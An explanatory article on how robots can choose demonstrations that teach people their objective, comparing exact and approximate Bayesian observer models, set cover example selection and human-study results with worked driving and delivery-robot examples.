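# Choosing examples of robot behavior for people who infer its objective only approximately

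## What a robot's examples tell the person watching

A self-driving car has to move into the right lane, where another car is traveling. It can speed up and merge ahead of that car, or brake and merge behind it. Its choice depends on how heavily its programming penalizes lost time compared with closeness to other traffic. A passenger who knows this balance will expect a cautious car to brake, which might otherwise startle them. Researchers in human-robot interaction try to teach people quickly how a robot makes such trade-offs by having it show a few well-chosen examples of its behavior. The examples succeed if someone who has watched them can predict what the robot will do in a new situation.

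The choice of examples matters because much of what a robot does reveals nothing about its priorities. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes a car on a highway with no other cars nearby. It would drive at the speed limit and stay in its lane whether its designers had made it timid or pushy. A lane change into an empty lane is just as uninformative. Cutting in front of another car is informative, because a timid car would have held back. Passengers who learn about the car only by riding in it may wait a long time to see it do something informative. In the driving simulator that Huang and colleagues built, most of the possible situations were uninformative.

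The robot could instead print its priorities as numbers. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cautions that people may find it hard to work out the best behavior from a numerical scoring rule, especially one with many terms. The paper also cites evidence that people understand a robot better when demonstrations accompany the numbers. According to Huang and colleagues, a passenger doesn't need the numbers, because a qualitative understanding of the trade-offs is enough.

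### Objectives, features and weights

The rule that scores a robot's behavior, and that the robot tries to maximize, is its objective, or reward function. A common way to write it comes from Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who had in mind tasks such as driving, where nobody can easily write down how to trade one desirable thing against another. They assumed that the reward is a linear combination of known features. For a whole stretch of behavior $\xi$ (a trajectory), this gives

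$$R_\theta(\xi) = \theta_1\phi_1(\xi) + \theta_2\phi_2(\xi) + \dots + \theta_k\phi_k(\xi).$$

Each feature $\phi_j$ is a measurable quantity added up over the trajectory, and each weight $\theta_j$ is how much one unit of that feature counts. Huang and colleagues used five features for their car: closeness to the other car, acceleration, departure from the initial speed, turning, and distance from the goal. A feature can be as complicated as the designer likes, so the linear form is less restrictive than it seems.

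In a given situation $E$ (the lanes, the other cars and their movements, the robot's starting point), the weights determine the robot's optimal behavior, which is the available trajectory with the highest score:

$$\xi_E^{\theta} = \arg\max_{\xi \in \Xi_E} R_\theta(\xi),$$

where $\Xi_E$ is the set of trajectories possible in that situation. An invented case with two features shows the mechanism. Both features carry negative weights, because the car should keep both small.

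| Maneuver | Closeness | Delay | Score, hasty car (weights −1, −3) | Score, cautious car (weights −3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge ahead | 0.8 | 0.1 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Merge behind | 0.2 | 0.6 | −2.0 | −1.2 |

The hasty car merges ahead of the other car, and the cautious one merges behind it. Without that car, closeness is always zero, so merging at once is best under either set of weights and the hasty and cautious cars behave identically.

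Even an informative example is consistent with a range of weights. In the table, merging ahead is optimal whenever the penalty on closeness is less than five sixths of the penalty on delay, so the maneuver gives only an upper bound on the ratio of the two. Doubling both weights doubles every score and changes no decision, so behavior can reveal the weights only relative to one another. A second situation can supply the opposite bound. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals* describes a robot that makes a two-action detour around a patch of mud. The person watching can infer that mud is costly, but not how costly. If the robot then drives straight through mud where going around would take much longer, the person also learns an upper limit on the cost.

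### How belief changes with each example

To describe this inference, researchers treat the person watching, the observer, as someone who holds a belief over many candidate weights at once. The prior $P(\theta)$ is the probability the observer gives to weights $\theta$ before seeing anything. The posterior is the same probability after the examples. Bayes' rule connects them. For examples $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$ shown in situations $E_1, \dots, E_n$,

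$$P(\theta \mid \xi_1,\dots,\xi_n) = \frac{P(\theta)\,\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\xi_i \mid \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(\theta')\,\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\xi_i \mid \theta')}.$$

The likelihood $P(\xi_i \mid \theta)$ is the probability the observer would assign to example $i$ if the robot were maximizing the objective with weights $\theta$. The likelihoods multiply because, given the weights, the robot's behavior in one situation doesn't help the observer predict its behavior in another. The denominator makes the probabilities sum to one.

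Suppose an observer thinks a car is equally likely to be hasty or cautious, and expects a hasty car to merge ahead with probability 0.9 and a cautious one with probability 0.2. After the observer sees the car merge ahead once, their belief that it is hasty rises from 50 percent to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 82 percent. A second such merge raises it to about 95 percent. Hasty and cautious cars are equally likely to merge into an empty lane, so seeing that merge doesn't change the observer's belief.

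The observer uses the posterior to predict what the robot will do in a new situation. They work out what the robot would do under each candidate objective, then weight each prediction by the probability of that objective. An observer who is 82 percent sure that the car is hasty will mostly expect it to cut in, but will allow for being wrong.

### Inverse planning and inverse reinforcement learning

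A good deal of evidence suggests that people read one another in roughly this way. If Alice walks past a Korean and a Lebanese food truck to reach a Mexican one, anyone watching will conclude that she knew the Mexican truck was there and that she prefers it. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) includes this example and still describes inverse planning as a standard cognitive model of how people infer one another's mental states. Inverse planning reverses ordinary planning by reasoning from actions to the goals that would have made them sensible.

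Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this idea into a quantitative theory. Their observer uses Bayes' rule to infer an agent's goal from its actions. The probability of a goal given the actions is proportional to the goal's prior probability times the probability that an agent with that goal would take those actions. The observer assumes the agent is only approximately rational, choosing each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's expected value. A parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent picks the best action.

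One test of the theory used animations of a dot moving through a simple maze toward one of three marked places. In the first experiment, 16 people rated how likely each place was to be the goal while the dot was still on its way. When the dot went around a wall that had a gap in it, people lowered their estimate that it was heading for the place directly beyond the gap, since a dot going there would have used the shortcut. The same path did not lower that estimate when the wall had no gap. The best version of the model, which allowed the dot to change its goal midway, made predictions that correlated with the average ratings at 0.97.

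That number overstates the support for the theory, because a crude rule did almost as well. The rule that the goal is whatever the dot last moved toward reached 0.96, and it fell short mainly where the latest moves were ambiguous and people drew on the earlier path. A second experiment, also with 16 people, asked about the dot's goal at earlier moments of a finished path and found a slightly larger gap, with the theory at 0.95 and the rule at 0.91. In the third experiment, which is the most relevant to robots that teach, 23 people saw up to four example paths and then judged which of two routes the same agent would take from a new starting point. A model that allowed for stops along the way correlated with their answers at 0.96. The crude rule, which had to be extended to make such predictions, reached 0.54, and a model with a single fixed goal reached −0.03. The case for inverse planning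 is therefore strongest where people have to generalize to a new situation.

This evidence is limited to mazes. The instructions described the dots as intelligent aliens moving toward goals, so participants did not have to decide whether there was a goal to find. The goals were places on a grid, which are much simpler to infer than how an agent weighs five features. The best-fitting value of $\beta$ also changed across experiments, from 2.0 to 0.5 and then to 5.0. Baker and colleagues attribute the drop to vaguer instructions and a harder task, and the rise to cleaner paths. If they are right, how strictly people expect an agent to follow its best course of action depends on the circumstances, and no single value of $\beta$ will suit every observer.

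People who watch artificial agents talk about goals, but not only about goals. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), participants watched software agents that were still learning a task, and their comments yielded 264 statements. The researchers counted 23 inferences about goals, such as "It is trying to avoid the ice", and 50 about how the agent made decisions, including one participant's description of a fixed pattern of steps down and to the right. The study was about learning, which probably drew attention away from goals, but an observer who has picked up a pattern of moves has learned something different from an objective. Another reason for caution is that full inverse planning takes a great deal of computation, which Chen and colleagues say has led some researchers to propose that people use less demanding strategies.

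The engineering counterpart is inverse reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning finds behavior that maximizes a given reward, and the inverse problem is to recover the reward from the behavior. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out this problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They identified its central difficulty, that a large set of reward functions fits any observed optimal behavior, and called it degeneracy. The difficulty remains, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the algorithms as different principles for picking one answer out of the many that fit equally well. Instead of picking one, Ramachandran and Amir combined prior knowledge with the observed actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions, the form of belief used above.

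Psychologists and engineers use the same mathematics to infer objectives from behavior, but they apply it differently. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, observe that cognitive scientists usually model quick inferences from a few observations and a lot of background knowledge, with discrete, structured mental states. Engineers tend to fit weights on continuous features to large sets of expert behavior. Teaching a person a robot's objective combines the engineers' weighted features with a learner who sees only a few examples, as in the psychological models.

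### The robot as teacher

In most inverse reinforcement learning, a machine infers a person's objective from the person's actions. Huang and colleagues swapped the roles, so the robot already has its true weights, written $\theta^*$, and the person has to infer them. This is a machine teaching problem, in which a teacher who knows the answer designs the data a learner will infer it from. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares the teacher to a geologist who can classify rocks but can't put that skill directly into a student's head, and so picks out informative samples. Choosing the examples well can greatly reduce how many the learner needs. To locate a cutoff on a line from 0 to 1 to within 0.001, a learner needs on the order of 1,000 randomly drawn labeled points, or about 10 if the learner chooses which points to ask about. A teacher can do it with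 two, one just to each side of the cutoff.

A robot has less freedom than the geologist might suggest. It does not pick its behavior, because in each situation it shows whatever is optimal under $\theta^*$. What it picks is the situations. The selection problem is to find the sequence that leaves the observer with the highest possible belief in the true weights:

$$\arg\max_{E_1,\dots,E_n} P\left(\theta^* \mid \xi_{E_1}^{\theta^*},\dots,\xi_{E_n}^{\theta^*}\right).$$

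The later paper *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) keeps much of this design, including a robot teacher that works from an estimate of the person's belief over reward weights.

To see what the solution depends on, compare the true weights with any rival $\theta$. By Bayes' rule the observer's odds between them are

$$\frac{P(\theta^* \mid \xi_1,\dots,\xi_n)}{P(\theta \mid \xi_1,\dots,\xi_n)} = \frac{P(\theta^*)}{P(\theta)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(\xi_i \mid \theta^*)}{P(\xi_i \mid \theta)}.$$

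The robot cannot change the observer's prior odds. An example can affect the observer's beliefs only through the likelihood ratio, so a good example is one that the observer considers probable under the true weights and improbable under the rivals. $P(\xi \mid \theta)$ describes the observer's judgment, so the robot has to assume some value for it.

The examples a robot should show depend on how the observer reasons, so a robot that assumes the wrong kind of observer may teach badly. In the example of the two cars, the observer starts out 50 percent sure that the car is hasty. A strict observer, who gives merging ahead a likelihood of 1 from the hasty car and 0 from the cautious one, is certain after one merge and learns nothing from further examples. An unsure observer, with likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.4, is only 60 percent sure after one merge and 69 percent sure after two. A robot that plans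 for the strict observer will stop after one example and leave the unsure one at 60 percent. This risk is especially serious when the robot looks for the shortest possible lesson. Zhu and colleagues show how far a mistaken model of the learner can mislead a teacher even in a trivial task, finding the slope of a line through the origin. One point on the line is enough for a learner who uses ordinary least squares. The same point gives the wrong slope to a learner whose method shrinks its estimates toward zero, so the teacher has to move the point off the line to compensate. A robot that shows only its real behavior cannot make that correction and can only look for better situations in which to show that behavior.

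Huang and colleagues thought that people are not strict, because a person watching a car does not know its exact position and speed at every instant and may not be able to tell a perfect trajectory from a very slightly worse one.

### Starting assumptions

Among other simplifications, the framework assumes that the observer knows which features matter and is unsure only about their weights. It does not cover a passenger who never considers that the car might penalize hard acceleration. Huang and colleagues left the question of how a robot and a person might agree on the features to future work.

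The robot always behaves optimally under the true weights, so any imprecision in the inference comes from the observer. Engineers usually assume the reverse, with a fallible person as the demonstrator.

The observer uses each example to shift probability among a fixed set of candidate objectives. That set must include the true objective, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability that starts at zero.

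Finally, the observer treats each example as something the robot happened to do, without asking why this situation came up rather than another. Zhu and colleagues note that the vast majority of machine teaching work makes the same assumption about its learners. But people often do ask, and a learner who knows that a helpful teacher picked the examples can draw stronger conclusions from them. Mark Ho and colleagues built this possibility into a model of demonstration in *Showing versus Doing* (2016).

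## Finding the smallest example set for an exact observer, and why it fails people

The simplest observer model assumes that the observer never misjudges an example. For every candidate objective, this exact observer knows which behavior would score highest in the situation at hand, and rejects the objective if the robot did anything worse. Huang and colleagues write the likelihood as

$$P(\xi \mid \theta) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } R_\theta(\xi) \ge R_\theta(\xi') \text{ for every } \xi' \in \Xi_E,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

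If two behaviors tie for best under an objective, the observer keeps that objective as a candidate whichever of them the robot shows. The observer never eliminates the true objective, because the robot always does what is best under it. An observer who starts with equal probability on every candidate keeps it equal among those that remain. The robot therefore only has to rule out the wrong candidates, and it can show its examples in any order.

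### A delivery robot

*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) describes a robot that delivers packages across a grid with patches of mud. The robot loses 1 point for every action and 3 more for entering mud. In a simplified version of this task, the observer knows the penalty for each action and considers five possible values for the mud penalty: 0.5, 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 6.

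In example A, the robot takes two extra actions to go around one mud square. Each action carries a penalty of 1, so the detour is best only if the penalty for mud is at least 2. In example B, a detour around one mud square would take four extra actions, and the robot drives through the mud. That is best only if the penalty for mud is at most 4.

| Candidate mud cost | Best choice in A's situation | Best choice in B's situation | Belief at the start | Belief after A | Belief after A and B |
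|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Cross | Cross | 1/5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | Cross | Cross | 1/5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (true) | Go around | Cross | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 4.5 | Go around | Go around | 1/5 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 6 | Go around | Go around | 1/5 | 1/3 | 0 |

Two examples leave the exact observer certain of the mud cost. A single crossing or detour around one mud square could not, because it sets only an upper or a lower limit on the cost. The observer learns nothing if the robot crosses a mud square where the detour would take six extra actions, because crossing would be no worse than the detour even at a mud cost of 6.

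The observer's certainty depends on the list of candidates being short. An observer who also considered mud costs of 2.5 and 3.5 would still have three candidates left after A and B. To tell them apart, the observer would need to see the robot in situations with more mud. Taking eight extra actions to avoid three mud squares is best only if mud costs at least about 2.67, which rules out 2.5. Crossing three mud squares to save ten actions is best only if mud costs at most about 3.33, which rules out 3.5.

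### From examples to half-spaces

When the weights can take any value, the observer cannot check them one at a time. Linear objectives offer a way around this. If the robot shows $\xi$ when it could have done $\xi'$, then $\xi$ must score at least as well under the true weights:

$$\theta^{\top}\big(\phi(\xi) - \phi(\xi')\big) \ge 0,$$

where $\phi(\xi)$ lists the feature totals of the trajectory. In example A, the detour has one fewer mud square than the direct route and two more actions. The difference in feature totals is $(-1, 2)$, and the inequality becomes $\theta_{\text{mud}} \le 2\,\theta_{\text{action}}$. Both weights are negative in this task, so mud is at least twice as costly as an action. Example B gives $\theta_{\text{mud}} \ge 4\,\theta_{\text{action}}$. The two inequalities can hold together only if $\theta_{\text{action}}$ is zero or negative, so an observer who did not know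 whether actions were costly could work that out as well.

Each inequality limits the plane of possible weights to one side of a line through the origin. With more features, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and the allowed side is a half-space. Several half-spaces overlap in a wedge that has its tip at the origin and extends outward without limit, because only the ratios of the weights matter.

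A complete record of the robot's behavior leaves a wedge that Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the behavioral equivalence class. For a policy $\pi$, which is a rule that gives the robot's action in every state, it is

$$\mathrm{BEC}(\pi) = \{\theta : \pi \text{ is optimal under } \theta\}.$$

They compute it with a result from Ng and Russell. For every state $s$, every best action $a$ and every alternative $b$, the weights must satisfy

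$$\theta^{\top}\big(\mu_\pi^{(s,a)} - \mu_\pi^{(s,b)}\big) \ge 0,$$

where $\mu_\pi^{(s,a)}$ holds the feature totals that the robot can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. These totals usually count later steps a little less than earlier ones. It is enough to consider a single departure from the policy at a time, because if no single departure ever pays, no combination of departures does.

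Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a grid of six cells, five white and one grey. The robot wants to reach the top left corner, and the grey cell lies directly between that corner and the top right one. The robot's policy is optimal whenever white cells carry a penalty and the grey cell's penalty is at least 2.539 times as large. A single trip from the top right corner, around the grey cell, conveys both conditions, while a trip from another cell shows only that grey is no better than white.

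An observer who wants to predict the robot only needs to infer weights in the equivalence class, since any weights there lead to the same behavior as the true ones. The smallest sufficient example set is therefore the smallest set whose half-spaces overlap in exactly that region.

### Selection as a covering problem

*Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) introduced the first method for selecting such examples. It estimates the observer's uncertainty by drawing weights at random and finding the fraction that satisfy every constraint so far, then repeatedly adds the example that shrinks this fraction the most. On small maps with two kinds of terrain, one example was often enough. It started where a short route over bad ground and a long route over good ground were almost equally good, so the robot's choice tightly constrained the trade-off between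 distance and terrain.

Brown and Niekum found two weaknesses in this approach. Random draws give poor estimates of the remaining region when there are many features. And if the robot demonstrates two equally good actions from the same state, the two half-spaces meet only along a flat slice, which has no volume. The algorithm then calculates that no uncertainty remains, even though the observer may know nothing about most of the features.

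Their own method, Set Cover Optimal Teaching, avoids volumes altogether. It treats the constraints that define the equivalence class as items on a checklist and looks for the fewest examples that tick off every item. Computer scientists know this as the set cover problem. The method has five steps:

1. Compute the robot's optimal policy and the expected feature totals for every state and action.
2. Write down all the half-space constraints that define the equivalence class.
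3. Delete the redundant ones. If mud costs at least 2, the constraint that it costs at least 1 adds nothing. A linear program can test each constraint by checking whether the others already imply it.
4. Run the robot from each possible starting state to get candidate examples, and list the constraints that each one supplies.
5. Pick the example that supplies the most constraints still missing, and repeat until none are missing.

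For the delivery robot, with the cost of an action known and one mud square at a time, step 3 leaves two constraints, a lower limit of 2 and an upper limit of 4. Example A supplies the lower limit and example B supplies the upper limit, so the algorithm stops after picking these two examples.

Picking the example with the biggest gain at each step doesn't always give the shortest list. Suppose there are six constraints, and the available examples supply {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 5} and {3, 4, 6}. The greedy rule picks the first example and then needs the other two as well, although those two would have been enough. Finding the shortest list is computationally hard in general. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) proves this for a related learner that copies a robot's actions instead of inferring its objective.

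However, as *Active Learning for Non-Parametric Choice Models* (2022) explains, the greedy rule's list is at most about $\ln n$ times as long as the shortest one when there are $n$ items to cover, and efficient algorithms cannot do much better in the worst case. With 20 constraints, the list is at most about three times as long as the shortest. Brown and Niekum give the guarantee as $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 percent, but that figure normally applies when the number of picks is fixed, and it compares how much the greedy picks cover with how much the best possible picks would cover.

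### The case for minimal sets

When the learner is a machine, the method works very well. Brown and Niekum tested it on 20 random 81-cell grids with eight features. Each example was a single action in a single state. A standard inverse reinforcement learning program then inferred an objective from the examples and planned its own behavior.

| Selection method | Average number of examples | States where the learner acted wrongly | Computing time |
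|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking the volume (10 million random draws) | 8.5 | 18.6% | 10,291 s |
| Set cover | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1.0 s |
| Set cover without deleting redundant constraints | 66.7 | 0.6% | 12.4 s |
| Random examples | 17.7 | 10.1% | 0 s |

The volume method produced the shortest lists only because it stopped too early. Set cover needed about twice as many examples and left almost no errors. With a similar number of random examples, the learner was wrong in a tenth of the states but lost little reward, so set cover's advantage was smaller than one might expect. Cakmak and Lopes reported a much larger advantage for selected examples, using whole trajectories on maps where most starting points reveal little. Their learner needed 16 times as many random examples as selected ones on two tasks, and 8 times as many on the other two.

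A short list of examples can also be proven sufficient. If the learner rejects every objective that fails to make the examples optimal, then covering all the constraints guarantees that it ends up in the equivalence class, and further examples can't teach it anything more about that environment.

The guarantee holds only for the environment the examples come from. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, proved that even unlimited feedback in one environment can fail to rule out wrong objectives that feedback in another would rule out. If every mud square in a warehouse had a two-action detour, the delivery robot could never show an upper limit on its penalty for entering mud there. Larian and colleagues therefore extended the set cover method to choose a few environments first and then examples within them. They tried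 it on two kinds of grid task, each with 50 layouts that shared an objective, and kept 10 of the layouts for testing. Demonstrations from about four to six layouts were enough for the learner to plan in the unseen ones with zero or nearly zero regret, which is the reward lost compared with the best possible behavior. The same number of randomly chosen examples left more regret.

A designer with little time to teach a machine that infers objectives exactly has good reason to use a minimal set of examples. The size of that set also gives designers a benchmark for other ways of teaching the same task.

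### One example for a self-driving car

Huang and colleagues applied the exact model to their driving simulator, which has 21,216 possible situations. The algorithm could choose up to ten examples and would stop when another one no longer raised the observer's belief in the true objective, which happened after one example. In the situation it chose, the car's path differed at least slightly from the best path under every other candidate objective, so the exact observer could reject all those objectives at once.

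A car can produce this result more easily than the delivery robot because its path can vary continuously. Suppose a car that is passing another one can move over by any fraction $x$ of a lane. It pays $a(1-x)^2$ for closeness and $b\,x^2$ for turning. The total is lowest at

$$x = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

The car moves over by 0.667 of a lane if closeness counts twice as much as turning, and by 0.677 if it counts 2.1 times as much. In a lane 3.5 meters wide, the difference is about 4 centimeters. An exact observer who sees the car move over by 0.667 of a lane rules out every ratio except 2. The delivery robot, by contrast, can only cross the mud or go around it, so many different mud costs produce the same path.

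Almost any list of driving examples is good enough for the exact observer. Huang and colleagues compared eight lists in simulation, seven chosen for different observer models and one at random, and all eight taught the exact observer equally well. They took this as a sign that the exact-observer model does not describe people, who probably learn more from some examples than from others. People who saw only the single example later predicted the car's behavior less well than people who saw the best list chosen for an approximate observer.

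### Where people differ from the exact observer

To use an example as the exact observer does, a person would have to know that the robot's path beats every alternative under one objective and loses to some alternative under another. A grid of five by five cells has 70 shortest routes between opposite corners, not counting detours, and a car has infinitely many possible paths. A person will think of only a few alternatives, and may miss the one that makes the example informative. Someone who watches example B and doesn't notice the four-action detour will assume that the robot had to cross the mud, and will learn nothing about its upper limit.

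The set cover method makes this worse because it derives its constraints from single departures from the robot's policy. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that these are not always the alternatives people have in mind, so the algorithm can count an example as informative when a person would not find it so.

The single driving example depends entirely on differences between paths that are too small for people to see. If a passenger can't tell a car that moves over by 0.667 of a lane from one that moves over by 0.677, the example doesn't rule out the second car's objective for that passenger, or any other objective whose best path looks about the same. Huang and colleagues expected real observers to need several examples for this reason.

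The same problem exists in a milder form wherever the algorithm prefers examples in which the robot's choice is only slightly better than the alternative. The more an exact observer can learn from an example, the finer the judgment a person tends to need to interpret it. Example A narrows the range of possible mud costs well because the detour saves only 1 point. A two-action detour around three squares of mud saves 7 points, so anyone can see why the robot takes it, but the exact observer can conclude only that mud costs at least two thirds of a point.

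*Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* provides evidence that people find such judgments hard. Its 162 participants watched a software agent play three simple grid games, including a version of the delivery task, and then had to produce the agent's best path in new situations. The researchers rated a test as harder if a narrower range of weights would produce the correct path. Participants found the best path in 89 percent of the easy tests, 68 percent of the medium ones, and 36 percent of the hard ones, where a small error about the weights leads to a different path.

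A minimal set also requires the observer to see and read every example correctly. Each example in the smallest set supplies information that no other example does, so an observer who looks away during example B remains at one third each for mud costs of 3, 4.5 and 6, and no later example will help. Misreading an example is more damaging. If the observer miscounts the detour in example A as four actions instead of two, they conclude that mud costs at least 4 and reject the true cost of 3. Example B then shows that mud costs at most 4, which rules out 4.5 and 6 and leaves no candidates. Applying Bayes' rule would then mean dividing zero by zero. Lee and colleagues identify this inability to cope with conflicting information as a weakness of exact models. An observer who lowered the probability of a poorly fitting cost instead of rejecting it could recover.

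One experiment in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compared examples chosen by the set cover method with less informative ones. Three groups of 18 people saw two or three examples per game. The group shown the set cover examples found the best path in 61 percent of the tests, compared with 65 percent for the group shown moderately informative examples and 67 percent for the group shown the least informative ones. These differences are small enough to be chance, so they don't show that the set cover examples were worse, but they do count against the exact model's prediction that those examples would be much better. The more information the examples contained by the algorithm's measure, the less informative people tended to rate them.

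The researchers suspected that two or three examples were too few for people, who can benefit from seeing a point repeated. The experiment could not test this directly because all three groups saw the same number of examples. A follow-up with 108 people used five examples per game. People who saw only highly informative examples, including the set cover ones, found the best path in 46 percent of the hard tests, compared with 34 percent for people who started with easier examples and worked up to these. The groups did about equally well overall. Close calls may therefore help people who see enough of them. The highly informative examples may also have resembled the hard tests, so that people copied what they had seen.

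The last problem is that a minimal set shows little of the robot's behavior. Huang and colleagues sorted the situations in their simulator into four types, each with two strategies, or qualitatively different behaviors. For example, a car that has to merge can go ahead of the other car or behind it, and a car stuck behind a slower one can stay there or change lanes to pass. The exact observer can infer the weights from one path and use them to work out all eight strategies. A person who sees one example has seen only one strategy. If they predict by recalling similar cases, they have no basis for predicting what the robot will do in most other situations, and they may predict the wrong strategy in a similar one. Huang and colleagues noticed that when people had seen only one of the two strategies for a type of situation, they tended to think the car would always use it.

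## Choosing examples for an observer who judges approximately

People who watch a robot can often tell only roughly what it would have done under a different objective. Huang and colleagues built this imprecision into their observer models. Their observers still compare the path the robot took with the path each candidate objective would have produced, but they don't reject a candidate over a tiny mismatch. *Enabling Robots to Communicate Reward Functions*, a short workshop abstract by Huang, Held and colleagues, outlines the same idea and calls it noisy inference.

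Each model is defined by what the observer does with an objective that fits imperfectly and how the observer measures the misfit.

### Dropping an objective or doubting it

Let $\xi$ be the path the robot took in situation $E$, and $\xi_E^{\theta}$ the path that would have been best under candidate weights $\theta$. Write the distance between them as $d(\xi_E^{\theta}, \xi)$. An observer who uses the tolerance update keeps the candidate if this distance is no greater than a threshold $\tau$, and drops it otherwise:

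$$P(\xi \mid \theta) \propto \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d(\xi_E^{\theta}, \xi) \le \tau,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This model describes a person who considers each objective either possible or impossible, and who rules one out only after seeing a clear mismatch with the robot's behavior. If the observer measures distance by lost reward and $\tau$ is zero, the model reduces to the exact observer.

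With the soft likelihood, also called the Boltzmann likelihood, the observer lowers a candidate's probability gradually:

$$P(\xi \mid \theta) \propto e^{-\lambda\, d(\xi_E^{\theta}, \xi)}.$$

This observer trusts an objective less the worse it fits, but doesn't rule it out at any finite distance. The rate $\lambda$ sets how quickly trust falls. When $\lambda$ is 1, a distance of 1 multiplies a candidate's weight by 0.37 and a distance of 2 multiplies it by 0.14. An observer with $\lambda$ close to zero learns almost nothing from any example, while one with a very large $\lambda$ behaves almost like an observer with zero tolerance.

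### Lost reward, physical distance and strategy

The first of the three distances is the regret of the robot's path under the candidate objective:

$$d_{\text{reward}}(\xi_E^{\theta}, \xi) = R_\theta(\xi_E^{\theta}) - R_\theta(\xi).$$

It represents a person who has trouble comparing the total scores of two paths. Such a person still considers an objective possible if the robot's path scores nearly as well under that objective as the best path does.

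The second distance is the average gap between the two paths, where $s_t^{\theta}$ and $s_t$ are the robot's positions on them at time step $t$:

$$d_{\text{physical}}(\xi_E^{\theta}, \xi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert s_t^{\theta} - s_t \rVert_2.$$

The human limit here is perception, since people can't distinguish paths that look alike. Huang's (2019) thesis, *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*, describes the method more fully and adds that straight-line distance approximates how people judge the similarity of object locations. The formula requires paths of equal duration, which the driving simulator supplies. The delivery robot's direct route and its detour take different amounts of time, so a designer would first have to align them.

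The third distance ignores all detail within a strategy:

$$d_{\text{strategy}}(\xi_E^{\theta}, \xi) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if both paths follow the same strategy,}\\ \infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

It describes a person who notices that the car merged behind the other one but not how much room it left.

These distances can lead to opposite conclusions about the same example. In the example of the hasty and cautious cars, an objective with weights of −0.9 on closeness and −1 on delay would score merging behind at −0.78 and merging ahead at −0.82, but the car merges ahead. An observer who measures lost reward barely doubts this objective, because the car gave up only 0.04 points. An observer who measures physical distance doubts it much more, because the car ended up in front of the other car instead of behind it. An observer who compares strategies rejects it outright. The opposite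 can happen when an objective penalizes closeness so heavily that an extra 20 centimeters of clearance are worth many points, because a person may not notice the 20 centimeters.

Two updates and three distances make six combinations but only five distinct models, because the tolerance and soft updates are equivalent under the strategy distance. Both keep a candidate at distance zero and drop one at infinite distance, since infinity exceeds any threshold $\tau$ and $e^{-\lambda\infty}$ is zero, so the values of $\tau$ and $\lambda$ have no effect. When Huang and colleagues later tested the models on people, participants learned best from examples chosen using the tolerance update with physical distance.

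Lost reward, unlike the other two distances, depends on the scale of an objective's weights. Halving all the weights leaves the robot's choices unchanged but halves every regret, so the observer becomes more forgiving of an objective that predicts the same behavior. The observer would never rule out an objective with all its weights near zero, whatever the example. Comparing candidates by lost reward therefore makes sense only if they share a scale, as they do in the delivery task, where every candidate sets the penalty for an action at 1.

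### The delivery robot and a soft observer

In the delivery task, the robot takes a two-action detour around one mud square in example A and crosses mud to save four actions in example B. Together, the examples leave the exact observer certain that the mud penalty is 3.

A soft observer who measures lost reward with $\lambda = 1$ learns much less. If the penalty for mud were only 0.5, the detour in A would lose 1.5 points, so the observer multiplies that candidate's weight by $e^{-1.5}$, or 0.22. With a penalty of 1.5, the detour would lose only 0.5 points, which gives a factor of 0.61. The detour is the best choice under the three higher penalties, so their factor is 1. In this calculation, the observer does not normalize the factors over the paths open to the robot and rescales only the final beliefs so that they sum to one.

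| Candidate mud cost | Regret in A | Regret in B | Belief after A and B | Belief after three showings of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 3 (true) | 0 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| 4.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

After two examples, the true cost is the most probable, but its probability is only 0.39 because the next most probable costs, 1.5 and 4.5, each lose only half a point in one of the examples. Showing both A and B three times raises the probability to 0.69, whereas repetition doesn't help an exact observer.

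That gain from repetition may be overstated, because multiplying the likelihoods treats each showing as independent evidence. The robot takes exactly the same path each time, so a second showing can help only if the observer judges it afresh. Someone who misjudged the length of a detour because of the camera angle will probably misjudge it again.

Different examples can help the soft observer more than repeats of A and B. On a square grid a detour always adds an even number of actions, so suppose the robot also works in a building with less regular corridors. In one place it takes a detour of five extra actions to avoid two mud squares, which implies that each mud square costs at least 2.5. In another it crosses two mud squares rather than take a detour of seven extra actions, which implies that each costs at most 3.5. The exact observer still concludes that the cost is 3, as it did from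 A and B, because 3 is the only one of the five candidates within both limits. The soft observer's belief in the true cost reaches 0.77 after these two examples, higher than after six showings of A and B.

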